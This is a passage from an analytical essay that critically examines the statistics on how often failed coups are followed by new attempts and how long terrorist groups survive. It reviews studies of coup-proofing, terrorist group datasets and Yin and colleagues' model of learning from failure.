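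These 23 rulers are not a random selection. Timoneda and colleagues needed each ruler to stay in place long enough to study him, so they left out any ruler overthrown by a coup within three years of the failed one. An eventual-success rate is meant to count those cases. The comparison therefore shows what surviving rulers do with the opportunity a failed coup gives them, but not how often that opportunity keeps them in power.

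In Benin, Mathieu Kérékou's personalism score rose from 0.23 before the failed coup of January 1975 to 0.65 by the end of the year. On Marshall's list, all five earlier coup attempts had succeeded, and all four later ones failed. Kérékou's response may have reduced the chance that a coup would succeed more than the chance that someone would attempt one.

### The next plotters' odds

The formula for an officer's decision in the previous section helps to explain why the effect of a purge is hard to predict. In the example there, with payoffs of 10 for winning and −5 for losing, an officer needed a chance of success above one in three. If a purge breaks up the networks he would rely on and lowers his chance from 40 to 20 per cent, he will not join a coup. If the ruler also executes the last plotters, and the payoff for losing falls to −10, the officer would need a chance above 50 per cent.

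But a purge can also frighten officers who had no plans. If an officer expects to be the next victim, doing nothing might be worth −3 to him instead of 0. With the payoff for losing back at −5, a coup is worth trying if its chance of success is above 13 per cent, so the 20 per cent chance that deterred the first officer is enough for him to act.

Zbiri's coup in Algeria followed this pattern. On 10 December 1967 Boumédiène dismissed or reassigned five members of the ruling council, including Zbiri's deputy, and Zbiri launched his coup within five days. Braithwaite and Sudduth summarise earlier work by Sudduth arguing that rulers purge when they feel safe, because if the risk of a coup is already high, officers will strike before the ruler can remove them.

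The period just after a failed coup is one of the safer times for a dictator to purge the military. Koga argues in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that any coup, successful or failed, temporarily weakens the elite's ability to act together against the dictator. Data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries supported the argument. Repressing opponents too little may also be risky. In *Tenure through Tyranny*, a study of 69 African and Latin American states between 1990 and 2006, rulers were more vulnerable to coups when they seemed to repress dissent less than the challenge would normally call for.

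### Does coup-proofing lower the risk?

Coup-proofing means making it harder for the armed forces to overthrow a ruler. Besides purges and the appointment of loyalists, it includes counterbalancing, or dividing the forces into rival units so that no commander controls enough of them to stage a coup. Stevens's paramilitary force and Gaddafi's guard units are examples of counterbalancing.

In *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, Albrecht doubts that coup-proofing makes officers less inclined to attempt coups. He found that the number of coups in the Middle East and North Africa fell between 1950 and 2013, but a ruler's risk of being overthrown by one during his time in office stayed the same. In his view, coup-proofing ends runs of coups and gives the ruler more time. Plotters then wait for a better moment, and tend to strike just after a change of ruler or when an ageing one has been in office too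 long.

The two findings are compatible because a country can have fewer coups even if each ruler is just as likely to be overthrown in one. Suppose that 60 per cent of rulers eventually fall to a coup. If each lasts three years, a country will have ten rulers and about six successful coups in 30 years. If coup-proofing lets each ruler last 15 years, it will have two rulers and about one successful coup in the same period. The risk per ruler is still 60 per cent, but the average risk per year falls from 20 per cent to 4. A five-year repeat rate depends on the yearly risk, so Albrecht's results are compatible with coup-proofing that greatly lowers that risk.

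Powell concluded in his doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing prevents coups, but he also found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when heavy coup-proofing coincided with a high risk of coups. According to *Rethinking Coup Risk*, several studies have linked counterbalancing alone to a lower risk of coups, while others, including one by Albrecht, have not.

The effect of coup-proofing is hard to measure partly because rulers choose when to do it. If rulers who fear a coup do it most, coup-proofed regimes will have more coups than others even if the measures work. If Sudduth is right that secure rulers do it most, those regimes will have fewer coups even if the measures are useless. The effect may also depend on the plotters' rank. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different reasons and opportunities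 for a coup, and that different measures stop them. A ruler who has just defeated a coup by captains may therefore reorganise his forces against them and leave himself exposed to his generals.

### Democracy or a tighter grip

Some rulers might respond to a failed coup by making concessions. Thyne and Powell, in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy*, found that an authoritarian country was about twice as likely to become a democracy in a given year if it had experienced a failed coup in the previous three years. They argue that a failed coup is a credible warning. A ruler who knows his own officers want him gone may decide that holding an election is less dangerous than waiting for the next attempt. If so, a failed coup could make another attempt less likely by removing the grievance behind the first.

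Democratisation is still unusual after a failed coup. If the chance in an ordinary year were 2 per cent and a failed coup doubled it, the chance would still be only 4 per cent.

*Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019) re-examines the cases behind the result. Powell also co-wrote the original study. The data included only 13 transitions to democracy after failed coups. In six of them the country had also had a recent successful coup, and in another five the ruler had lost power in some other way, as in the Dominican Republic, where assassins killed Rafael Trujillo. The other two were Zambia and Madagascar. In Madagascar the president had already scheduled elections before the attempt in July 1992, and the people who seized a radio station were followers of a radical preacher.

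Zambia best supports Thyne and Powell's argument. In June 1990, after days of protests, President Kenneth Kaunda promised a referendum on whether to keep the one-party state. Soldiers then announced his overthrow on the radio, and crowds celebrated in the streets before the coup collapsed. Kaunda dropped the referendum and allowed multiparty elections, which he lost. Powell and colleagues accept that the coup helped change his policy, but note that the protests had already won concessions.

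Timing is also a problem because the data record when a country's institutions became democratic enough to pass a threshold, which can be years after the decision to hold elections. In Mali, soldiers overthrew the dictator in March 1991 and began a transition, which other officers tried to stop in a failed coup that July. Mali became a democracy in 1992, so the statistics count it as democratising after a failed coup, although the plotters were trying to stop the transition.

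Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually strengthens whatever course the ruler was already on. Kenya under Daniel arap Moi had become a one-party state by law two months before junior airmen tried to overthrow him in August 1982. Moi detained opposition leaders, replaced the heads of the air force and the police, and drove out Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister whose allies then lost many of their seats in an early election. In Burkina Faso, the failed coup of 2015 gave a transitional government the chance to dissolve the presidential guard that had attacked it, and elections went ahead. Powell and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't show how often it holds.

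Other evidence points to entrenchment. Timoneda and colleagues cite a replication by their co-author Chin, which found that some kinds of successful coup made democracy more likely but that failed coups did not. They also cite Derpanopoulos and colleagues (2016), who found that a failed coup rarely leads to a change of regime. A few rulers may still open up, as Kaunda did, but the average rise in personalism suggests that most dictators concentrate power instead.

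### The response is part of the rate

The rate of repeat attempts reflects everything the ruler did after the failed coup, so it does not show how many people would have tried again if he had done nothing. A low rate could mean that few people wanted to try again, or that many did and the ruler stopped them.

Comparing rulers who purged with rulers who didn't will not settle the matter either. Suppose that without a purge, the five-year repeat rate is 80 per cent in dangerous countries and 40 per cent in calmer ones, and that a purge cuts either rate by a quarter. If only the rulers of dangerous countries purge, the rate is 60 per cent after a purge and 40 per cent without one, so purging seems to raise the risk. If only the rulers of calmer countries purge, the rates are 30 per cent and 80 per cent, so purging seems to prevent well over half of renewed attempts, when it actually prevents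 a quarter.

In the West African count, repeat attempts clustered in the first year after a failure, possibly because reorganising an army takes time. In the data that Timoneda and colleagues used, personalism kept rising for about two years after a failed coup, so plotters who moved early would have faced a ruler who had not finished reorganising the army. Marshall's list does not record what each ruler did, so it cannot be used to test this explanation. The 54 per cent figure is a reasonable starting point for a new failed coup only if the government responds about as forcefully as the West African governments did.

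## How long terrorist groups survive

After a failed coup, another officer in the same country can try again, but a terrorist group may not survive a failed plot. If its members go to prison, fall out or lose interest, that group will make no further attempts, although others may. Any estimate of how often the same group tries again therefore depends on how long groups last, and for 25 years many writers on terrorism relied on one sentence in an encyclopedia for that figure.

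### Rapoport's estimate

In a 1992 article on terrorism, the political scientist David Rapoport suggested that of modern terrorist organisations, "perhaps as many as 90 percent last less than a year." He thought nearly half of those that survived the first year were gone by the tenth. If he was right, about 100 of every 1,000 new groups reach a second year and a little over 50 reach a tenth.

*Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?* (Phillips, 2017) traces how scholars used the estimate in its title, which Rapoport made in a 1992 encyclopedia article. Nobody could test it then, because there was no worldwide dataset of terrorist groups. Scholars repeated it anyway, often to explain why the few groups that survive deserve study. Bruce Hoffman included it in *Inside Terrorism*, a standard book in the field, and Phillips found it in dozens of other studies. Some gave no source,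 and one changed Rapoport's "perhaps as many as" to "well over." Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies how terrorism ends, wrote that the figure needed updating, and a few researchers noted in footnotes that their own data contradicted it, but neither had much effect. In the encyclopedia's 2004 edition, Rapoport applied it only to left-wing groups, but most of the scholars who cited the original article missed the change.

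### Eight lists of groups

Phillips tested Rapoport's estimate against the eight largest worldwide datasets of terrorist groups. He left out datasets that include only groups with a minimum number of attacks, because they exclude the short-lived groups that the estimate is about.

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) lists 648 groups, mainly from a database of incidents kept by RAND, an American research organisation. *On the Duration and Sustainability of Transnational Terrorist Organizations* (Blomberg, Engel and Sawyer) uses ITERATE, a list of attacks with some international element, such as a foreign victim. Vittori drew a random sample of 100 groups from a list of 897. Gaibulloev and Sandler compiled another dataset, as did Phillips. The datasets by Dugan, by Young and Dugan, and by Miller all come from the Global Terrorism Database.

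| Dataset | Groups | Years | Source | Lasted a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Libicki | 648 | 1968–2006 | RAND | 25% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 586 | 1970–2007 | RAND, Jones and Libicki | 26% |
| Phillips | 633 | 1987–2005 | RAND, Global Terrorism Database | 28% |
| Vittori | 100 | 1968–2007 | RAND | 59% |
| Blomberg and colleagues | 1,414 | 1968–2007 | ITERATE | 67% |
| Young and Dugan | 2,223 | 1970–2010 | Global Terrorism Database | 68% |
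| Miller | 2,437 | 1970–2013 | Global Terrorism Database | 71% |
| Dugan | 2,013 | 1970–2007 | Global Terrorism Database | 74% |

None of the figures reaches 90 per cent. Phillips offers their average, 52 per cent, as a rough guide, but no dataset is close to it. Three lie between 25 and 28 per cent and the other five between 59 and 74. The average also counts the Global Terrorism Database three times, and treating those three datasets as one lowers it to 46 per cent.

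The three lowest figures come from the three datasets with the fewest groups, apart from Vittori's sample, which represents a longer list. Phillips thinks this is probably because small, short-lived groups are the easiest to overlook. Without those three datasets, the average rises to 68 per cent. But the longest lists may overcount, because some of the names on them may not belong to separate groups.

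None of the eight datasets goes beyond 2013, so they miss the period after Islamic State declared its caliphate in 2014.

### The tenth year

Rapoport also claimed that nearly half of the surviving groups are gone by their tenth year. This claim has received less attention, but Phillips checked it in four of the datasets. The last column shows the share of all groups that reach a tenth year, which is the product of the two survival rates.

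| | Gone within a year | Of the rest, gone before the tenth year | Reach the tenth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's estimate | 90% | nearly half | just over 5% |
| Dugan | 74% | 78% | 6% |
| Jones and Libicki | 25% | 62% | 29% |
| Phillips | 28% | 58% | 30% |
| Gaibulloev and Sandler | 26% | 35% | 48% |

Dugan's data differ from Rapoport's figure for the first year but almost match his figure for the tenth. In the other three datasets, a new group is at least five times as likely to reach ten years as he supposed. Phillips is cautious about these figures because a dataset that ends in 2007 cannot show whether a group formed in 2004 lasted ten years, and keeping only groups that formed early enough would leave much smaller samples.

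Terrorist groups are most likely to end in their first year. In Dugan's data, 74 per cent of groups end in that year, and an average of about 16 per cent of the surviving groups end in each of the next nine. The corresponding figures are 25 and about 10 per cent in Jones and Libicki's data, and 26 and about 5 per cent in Gaibulloev and Sandler's.

The share of terrorist groups that end within a year varies less by ideology than by dataset. Four of the datasets classify groups by motive, and in all four left-wing groups are the most likely to end that soon, which fits the later version of Rapoport's claim. In Phillips's own data, 33 per cent of left-wing groups ended within a year, compared with 17 per cent of religious groups and 12 per cent of ethnic ones. In Vittori's sample, the figures are 67 per cent for left-wing groups, 55 per cent for religious groups and 61 per cent for ethnic ones.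 Vittori's 67 per cent is the highest rate for left-wing groups in the four datasets, but it is still far below 90 per cent.

### Why the lists disagree

Compilers of these lists have to decide which names belong to real groups. One organisation may claim attacks under several names, and a person acting alone may invent a group to claim his. Suppose there are 100 real groups, of which 30 end within a year, and another 100 invented names that were each used once. Counting the invented names as groups would raise the share that end within a year from 30 to 65 per cent. Gaibulloev and Sandler removed names that RAND had listed more than once for the same group. The Global Terrorism Database includes attacks by organisations that few people would call terrorist groups, such as the Medellín and Cali drug cartels.

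RAND's database covered only international incidents until 1998, as Jones and Libicki mention in a note, so it could easily be missing a small group that planted two bombs in its own country in 1975 and then broke up.

Researchers also date the beginning and end of a group differently. Jones and Libicki count from the first sign that a group exists and is committed to violence to the earliest evidence that it has dissolved or given up terrorism. Blomberg and colleagues look only at attacks, so they count a group as ended once it stops attacking, even if it still meets and recruits. Suppose a group forms in 1970, attacks foreign targets in 1973 and 1974, and disbands in 1980. It lasted about ten years by Jones and Libicki's rules, but one or two by Blomberg and colleagues' rules.

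Vittori estimated that 59 per cent of groups were short-lived, while Jones and Libicki found 25 per cent. Both studies relied on RAND, and differences in how they dated groups probably explain part of the gap. Vittori's full list has 897 groups, of which about 530 would be short-lived at her rate. Her list is 249 names longer than Jones and Libicki's, but even if all the extra groups were short-lived, removing them would leave about 280 among 648, or 43 per cent. Chance could account for some of the remaining gap, because her estimate comes from a sample of only 100 groups.

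### What helps a group last

Blomberg and colleagues estimated how the hazard changes as a group ages. They used a standard formula for lifespans, the Weibull model, in which the hazard at age t is

h(t) = λ × p × t^(p − 1),

where λ sets the general level of risk and p determines whether it rises or falls. If p is below 1, the hazard falls with age. If it is above 1, the hazard rises. Across all 1,414 groups p was below 1, so the longer a group had been active, the more likely it was to still be active the next year. Most of the decline came right at the start, because so many groups were what the paper calls "one-hit wonders", which attacked and were never heard of again. Among the groups that did attack repeatedly, p was above 1, and their median life was five to seven years.

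The hazard can fall with age even if experience doesn't make any group safer, because weak groups tend to end first. Lasting differences between countries can similarly look like an after-effect of coups in the coup trap. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups, 70 are weak, with an 80 per cent chance of ending in any year, and 30 are strong, with a 10 per cent chance. In the first year 59 per cent of the groups end, followed by 34 per cent of the remainder in the second year and 17 per cent in the third, although each group's own risk stays the same. The rising hazard that Blomberg and colleagues found among repeat attackers needs similar care, because every group in their sample had already survived long enough to attack again. They acknowledge that selecting groups this way pushes p upwards.

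Conditions in the countries where groups operate had modest effects on how long the groups survived. A 10 per cent rise in income per head was associated with about four more months of survival, and a 10 per cent larger population with about two.

Phillips (2018), in *Terrorist Group Survival as a Measure of Effectiveness*, compared the worldwide studies of why some terrorist groups survive longer than others and found few consistent results. The most consistent was for group size, with larger groups lasting longer in six of the seven studies that measured it. Groups in countries with large populations, where they have more people to hide among, lasted longer in four of eight studies. Whether the country was a democracy seemed to make no difference, and groups with religious aims did not reliably last longer. One study found that groups were more likely to end after losing their leaders.

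A group's size is a less useful predictor of its survival than it appears. Nearly two thirds of the groups in Jones and Libicki's data had fewer than 100 members, and some of these were small because they hadn't existed long enough to grow. Alliances are hard to interpret for the same reason. All three studies that measured them found that groups with allies lasted longer, but some association would appear even if allies didn't help, because a group that breaks up after two months has had little time to find one.

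Allies plausibly help terrorist groups survive by supplying weapons, training and local knowledge. When the Pakistani group Lashkar-e-Taiba wanted to attack India's main cities, it worked with groups already there instead of building its own network. Phillips (2014), in *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity*, studied groups between 1987 and 2005 and found that alliances were associated with the largest gains in survival where governments were more capable or less democratic, which is where groups should need the most help. Short-lived groups have less time to find allies, but that does not obviously explain this pattern.

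Studies of competition between groups have produced contradictory findings. According to *Reputation Building as a Strategy for Terror Group Survival* (2021), Young and Dugan argue that competition drives groups out of existence, leaving only those with greater resources. Phillips (2015), in *Enemies with Benefits*, found that groups with violent rivals generally lasted longer, and never found that a rivalry made a group more likely to end. Young and Dugan measure competition by the number of groups in a country, whereas Phillips counts groups that fought each other. Many small groups in one country may leave each other short of recruits, while open fighting may force civilians to choose a side, which would bring each group more supporters. It is also possible that only groups with some strength get into such fights.

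### How groups end

Jones and Libicki sorted the endings by main cause. In 43 per cent of cases, the group gave up violence for ordinary politics, and in 40 per cent the police or intelligence services arrested or killed its key members. The group won in 10 per cent of cases, and military force defeated it in 7 per cent.

These percentages cover only 268 groups. A research brief on the same study, RAND's *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), reports that another 136 groups splintered, with their members joining other groups or founding new ones, and 244 were still active in 2006. Jones and Libicki left the splintered groups out of the percentages because their members had not stopped using terrorism. That is sensible for a study of how terrorism stops, but it omits one of the ways groups end. The table includes the splintered groups, and its other counts are calculated from the published percentages.

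| How the group ended | Approximate number | Share without splintering | Share with splintering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splintering | 136 | – | 34% |
| Politics | 115 | 43% | 28% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 19 | 7% | 5% |

Splintering was the most common ending. In about a third of cases, the group disappeared from the list while its members carried on elsewhere.

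Name changes can have the same effect on a list. Al-Qaida in Iraq joined several smaller groups in January 2006 to form the Mujahideen Shura Council, which gave way to the Islamic State of Iraq that October. A researcher who follows names instead of people could record the council as a group that lasted less than a year, rather than as part of a single organisation that grew into Islamic State.

"Politics" covers very different endings. The IRA stopped after long negotiations and a peace agreement. The FMLN in El Salvador disarmed after the 1992 peace accords and became a political party. Gracchus Babeuf, a French group, carried out several attacks in 1990 and 1991 to protest American policy in the Gulf, then returned to peaceful activism. Groups with narrow aims were more likely to end this way, partly because a government can concede a policy change more easily than a revolution.

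Some groups won through events they did not cause. The Armenian Resistance Group disbanded after the Soviet Union collapsed and Armenia became independent, though it had no part in the collapse. RAND reports that groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while those with fewer than 1,000 rarely did. Phillips calculates from the same data that groups that had ended lasted seven years on average, and victorious ones almost twelve. The seven-year average leaves out every group still active in 2006, including some that had lasted for decades.

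Cronin (2006) warns in *How al-Qaida Ends* that terrorist organisations are often most dangerous in their final stages. A group may therefore make several attempts in the year it ends.

### From lifespans to repeat rates

None of these figures gives the rate at which a group tries again after a failure. A group that sets off six bombs between January and June and then breaks up counts as one that lasted less than a year, even though it struck five more times after its first attack. Jones and Libicki may list another group as lasting ten years even though it attacked only twice. So even if 70 per cent of groups disappear within a year, the repeat rate could be above or below 30 per cent.

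The measurements also start at the wrong point. Blomberg and colleagues begin with a group's first successful attack, and Jones and Libicki with the first sign of its existence. Lists drawn from the Global Terrorism Database begin with the first recorded attack, successful or not. None starts specifically from a failed operation, and a group that the police broke up while it was planning its first attack may never appear at all. Suppose 100 cells form, the police arrest 60 before they can act, and the other 40 carry out attacks, with 20 of them lasting more than a year. A list of attackers would give a survival rate of 50 per cent, but the rate for all 100 cells is 20 per cent.

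There is little evidence that a failed operation leads to a group's collapse. Blomberg and colleagues found that groups that carried out more attacks lasted longer, and concluded that success helps groups survive. But they compared groups by how often they attacked, not by whether their attacks succeeded. Stronger groups may both attack more often and last longer. The factors that Phillips reviews are mostly traits of groups and countries, and do not include the outcome of a particular operation.

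In several of Jones and Libicki's examples, arrests followed successful attacks. Their main case of a group ended by policing is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The Black Liberation Army, which former Black Panthers founded in the United States in 1971, ambushed the police about 20 times. Eighteen members were in jail by 1974, and the rest were responsible for only a handful of later incidents. The United Freedom Front claimed about ten bombings around New York before the police arrested all seven of its known members in 1984 and 1985. Jones and Libicki chose these cases to illustrate policing, so the cases cannot show how often a group collapses after a success rather than a failure.

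When a group collapses soon after a failed attack, the failure may have caused the collapse, or the group's decline may have caused the failure. A botched bombing may leave the police with a suspect, a vehicle and phone records, which lead to the arrests that end the group. But a group that has already lost its best bomb-maker is also more likely to botch a bombing. Researchers could run a first test with the Global Terrorism Database, in which START marks each attack as a success or a failure, by comparing how long otherwise similar groups lasted after successful and failed attacks.

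## How often a terrorist group succeeds after failed attacks

The Global Terrorism Database records how many people each attack killed, so researchers can check whether a group that failed at first ever killed anyone. *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) did this with 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations between 1970 and 2017. In one part of the analysis, 446 groups (58 per cent) killed somebody after failing and 321 never did. That percentage is not the chance that a group will succeed after a failed plot, mainly because it leaves out groups that failed once and never tried again.

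### What counts as success

Yin and colleagues count an attack as a success if it killed at least one person and as a failure otherwise. START's test is more lenient, so the same attack can be a success in its database and a failure in this study. In the preprint, *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019), they explain that terrorists' aims vary too much for one definition of success to fit them all. They chose deaths as the measure to be consistent with how they treated grant applications and start-ups, which they also studied. They accept that not every attack is meant to kill, but point out that 84.7 per cent were assassinations, bombings or assaults, which are usually aimed at people. They got similar results when they included only these three types.

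The definition still fits some groups poorly. Under it, a group that burns down empty buildings for ten years, taking care to hurt nobody, has a long run of failures even if it achieves everything it wants, while a group that misses its target and kills a passer-by has succeeded.

A group counts as unsuccessful if it never killed anyone and had been inactive for at least five years since its last failure. The five-year rule excludes groups that may have been preparing their next attack when the record ended.

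### Chance and learning

A group that succeeds after several failures may have learned from them or just been lucky. If only luck matters, a group with a 30 per cent chance of killing someone in each attack will fail ten times in a row about 3 per cent of the time, and its tenth attack will be no more likely to kill anyone than its first. If groups learn, their later attacks should succeed more often and long runs of failure should be even rarer.

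Yin and colleagues found mixed evidence that terrorist groups learn from failed attacks. They used the number of people wounded to measure how close a non-lethal attack came to killing. Among groups that eventually killed, the last failed attack before the success wounded more people than the first, as expected if the groups were learning. But runs of failure were longer than chance alone would produce, whereas learning should have shortened them.

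Their model tries to explain both results. It treats an attempt as a set of separate parts, each with a quality score between 0 and 1. Before each new attempt, the group either makes a new version of a part or reuses the best version from its last k attempts, so k measures how far back the group's memory goes. A new version takes one unit of time and gets a random score, which may be worse than the old one. Reusing a version takes no time and keeps its score. The chance that the group makes a new version is

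p = (1 − x*)^α,

where x* is the best score in the last k attempts. The number α, which is above zero, controls how willing the group is to leave a good part alone. When α is large, the group usually keeps a part that scores well.

The table shows one part over four attempts by two imaginary groups, with α set at 0.6. One group remembers only its last attempt (k = 1) and the other its last two (k = 2). Both start with the same luck.

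| Attempt | Score, k = 1 | Chance of a new version next time | Score, k = 2 | Chance of a new version next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 81% | 0.30 | 81% |
| 2 | 0.80 (new) | 38% | 0.80 (new) | 38% |
| 3 | 0.10 (new) | 94% | 0.10 (new) | 38% |
| 4 | 0.45 (new) | 70% | 0.80 (reused) | 38% |

Both groups find a good version of a part at the second attempt and replace it with a bad one at the third. The group with k = 1 remembers only the bad version, so it almost certainly starts again. The group with k = 2 also remembers the good version and will probably go back to it. If an attempt had 100 parts in this state, the k = 1 group would have to remake about 94 before its fourth attempt and the k = 2 group about 38, so the k = 2 group would be ready much sooner.

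A group loses a good version only if it makes new ones k times in a row. For the version that scored 0.80, the chance of losing it this way is 38 per cent with k = 1, 15 per cent with k = 2 and 6 per cent with k = 3. The best versions are safer still, because a group rarely tries to replace them. Yin and colleagues show that there is a threshold at

k* = 1/α,

which is about 1.7 in this example. Below it, a group loses even its best versions too quickly to build on them, and its attempts soon stop getting better or faster. They call this stagnation. Above the threshold, the group keeps improving, and the wait before its nth new attempt shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−γ).

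The exponent γ is 1 − k*/k when k is between k* and k* + 1, and stays at 1/(k* + 1) for larger k. With α at 0.6, γ is 0 for a group that remembers one attempt, 0.17 for two and 0.375 for three or more. The tenth wait would be about 68 per cent as long as the first for a group that remembers two attempts, and 42 per cent for one that remembers three or more. Remembering more than three makes no further difference, because a group that remembers three usually finds a better version before it forgets the old one.

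In the model, two groups that look the same at first can therefore have very different futures. Yin and colleagues could test the idea of reuse directly only for scientists applying for grants, by comparing the subject terms in successive applications. They had no similar record of what terrorist groups kept or changed.

### The evidence on terrorist groups

Among about 400 terrorist groups with at least two failures before their last attempt, those that later killed people and those that never did had runs of failure of statistically indistinguishable length, so the successful groups had not simply been more persistent. Their first failures had also wounded similar numbers of people. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference.

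Groups that later killed wounded more people in their second failed attack than in their first, while groups that never killed showed no such increase. The waits between attacks also shortened only for groups that later killed. In the preprint, Yin and colleagues estimate γ, which measures how quickly the waits shorten, at about 0.67 for these groups, so if the first wait was 100 days, the fourth would be about 40. When they compared each group only with itself, γ fell to 0.41, which makes the fourth wait about 56 days. They measured the trend only up to the fourth failure because few groups had failed more often than that before killing anyone.

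This evidence is weaker for terrorists than for the grant applicants that Yin and colleagues also studied. In the preprint, the two kinds of group differed in how quickly the waits changed, with a P value of 0.0499. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05. The published article uses a different version of the test and gives a P value of 0.094.

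The difference in wounded at the second failure also depends on the five-year rule. The next table shows the results when Yin and colleagues required three or seven years of inactivity instead.

| Years of inactivity before a group counts as unsuccessful | Groups that later killed | Groups that never killed | Share that later killed | P value for the difference at the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
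| 3 | 238 | 198 | 55% | 0.078 |
| 5 | 231 | 173 | 57% | 0.033 |
| 7 | 216 | 152 | 59% | 0.083 |

Only the five-year rule gives a P value below 0.05. Under all three rules, however, the difference has the same direction and the improvement among groups that later killed passes the test, so this does not overturn the finding. It does mean that a group's second failure is not a reliable basis for forecasting whether it will go on to kill. *Nature* has since attached a notice of amendments to the article, so anyone who needs exact figures should check the amended version.

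### Does a long run of failures mean success is near?

The model implies that a group's chance of success in any given month stays about the same after failed attacks. In its simplest version, a new part of an attack has a fixed chance of bringing success, and a part that has already failed has none. A group that reuses more of its old parts attacks sooner, but each attack is less likely to succeed. In the preprint, Yin and colleagues show that the chance of success at the nth attempt falls in proportion to n^(−γ), as do the waits between attempts, so the two effects cancel out. With γ at 0.67, a tenth attempt would be about a fifth as likely to succeed as the first, but the group would be making attempts about five times as often.

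A mixture of strong and weak groups could also produce long runs of failure, even if no group learned or forgot anything. The strong groups would soon succeed, so those still failing after several attempts would be mostly weak. Such a mixture can similarly make the risk that a group will end fall as the group ages.

Yin and colleagues reject the explanation that some groups are simply better than others. They argue that better groups should have wounded more people in their first attack, but the number wounded did not predict which groups would later kill. Long runs of failure were also common both among groups whose first attacks had gone well and among those whose first attacks had gone badly. This argument depends on the number wounded in a first attack being a good measure of ability. It may not be, because one attack is a small sample and a capable group that wants to avoid casualties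 will wound nobody.

### Why 58 per cent is not a base rate for a plot

The 58 per cent leaves out groups that carried out one non-lethal attack and then disappeared, because researchers can only measure the wait between attempts if a group made at least two. Blomberg and colleagues found many such groups in their data. If 1,000 are missing here, adding them to the 321 groups that never killed would reduce the share of groups that killed after a first failure to 446 out of 1,767, or 25 per cent. The real number of missing groups may be higher or lower, but including any of them would reduce the 58 per cent.

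Recent groups also push the figure up, because those that started shortly before the record ended are in the total only if they succeeded. A group that failed in 2015 and killed someone in 2016 counts as a success, but one that failed in 2015 and had killed nobody by the end of 2017 is left out because five years had not passed.

The 58 per cent figure also has no time limit. A group that killed its first victim twelve years after its first failure counts the same as one that did so the following week, so the figure is not a five-year rate and cannot be compared directly with the 30 per cent eventual-success rate for failed coups in West Africa. "Success" here means causing any death, a much lower standard than seizing a government. The published article also tests thresholds of 5, 10 and 100 deaths, but only to check whether the waits still shrank, not to count the groups that reached them.

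Someone who wants the chance that a group will kill after the police have broken up one of its plots would need to multiply at least three probabilities:

P(the group survives) × P(it tries again, if it survives) × P(it kills, if it tries again).

The 58 per cent is an imperfect estimate of only the last of these, the chance that a group succeeds once it tries again. If half of the groups survived a failed plot and 60 per cent of those tried again, about 17 per cent of all the groups would succeed. The survival and retry rates in this example are invented. The survival studies in the previous section come closest to providing the survival rate, but they do not start from a failed plot, and their estimates of how many groups last more than a year range from about a quarter to three quarters.

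### Do experienced groups attack faster?

Clauset and Gleditsch (2012) also found that the time between a group's attacks shrinks, but they attribute this to growth rather than learning. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* covers nearly 400 groups between 1968 and 2008. They argue that a group's size limits how often it can attack, because every attack takes people and time to prepare. Attacks bring publicity and recruits, and the recruits form new cells that prepare attacks in parallel. If each cell needs 120 days, a group with one cell attacks every 120 days, while a group with four attacks every 30 days on average, even though no cell has become faster.

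Clauset and Gleditsch simulated 10,000 such groups and found that the wait between attacks was inversely proportional to the number of attacks so far. This is the same kind of curve as Yin and colleagues', with γ equal to 1. The result held however many recruits each attack brought, as long as it brought some. The exponent is lower if fighters become a smaller share of the organisation as it grows, for example because new members do political or charitable work. This answers one objection in Yin and colleagues' preprint, that Clauset and Gleditsch's explanation allows only an exponent of 1.

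Growth could therefore explain Yin and colleagues' main result about timing. Groups that attract recruits would attack more and more often and be more likely to kill someone eventually, while groups in decline would slow down and then stop. The difference between them would appear early, as it does in the data, even if no group learned from its failures. Growth explains the increase in wounded less easily, because Clauset and Gleditsch found that larger and more experienced groups did not carry out deadlier attacks.

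That finding about severity doesn't necessarily contradict the improvement that Yin and colleagues report, because the two studies measure different things. Yin and colleagues count the people wounded in a group's attacks before its first fatal one, while Clauset and Gleditsch look at deaths over a group's whole life. A group might improve enough to kill its first victim and then stop getting deadlier.

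If Clauset and Gleditsch are right about severity, the number of attacks a group attempts matters more than its experience. Suppose each attack has a 10 per cent chance of killing at least ten people, whichever group carries it out. A group that makes three attacks then has a 27 per cent chance of killing that many in at least one of them, and a group that makes twenty has an 88 per cent chance. A small, new group could also do it at the first attempt, so a few failed attacks are little reassurance.

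Studies of how fast groups attack can wrongly suggest that groups speed up, because only the fast groups reach the later attacks. Suppose that half of all groups attack every 10 days and half every 100 days, and that each group lasts two years. Every group will have a fifth attack, but only the fast groups will have a twentieth. The average wait will be 55 days before the fifth attack and 10 days before the twentieth, although no group has sped up. Comparing each group with itself avoids this problem, and in that comparison Yin and colleagues' exponent fell from 0.67 to 0.41.

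### The Red Queen and its critics

The physicist Neil Johnson and his co-authors found a similar pattern in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, listed every day on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in each province and measured the intervals between those days. The intervals followed

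τ(n) = τ(1) × n^(−b),

where τ(1) is the first interval and b shows how quickly the intervals shrink. Across provinces, b was higher where the first interval was longer, according to the formula b = 0.91 × log₁₀ τ(1) − 1.25. A province with a first interval of 100 days would have a b of 0.57, and its tenth interval would be about 27 days. If the first interval was 10 days, b would be −0.34 and the tenth interval would be about 22 days, longer than the first.

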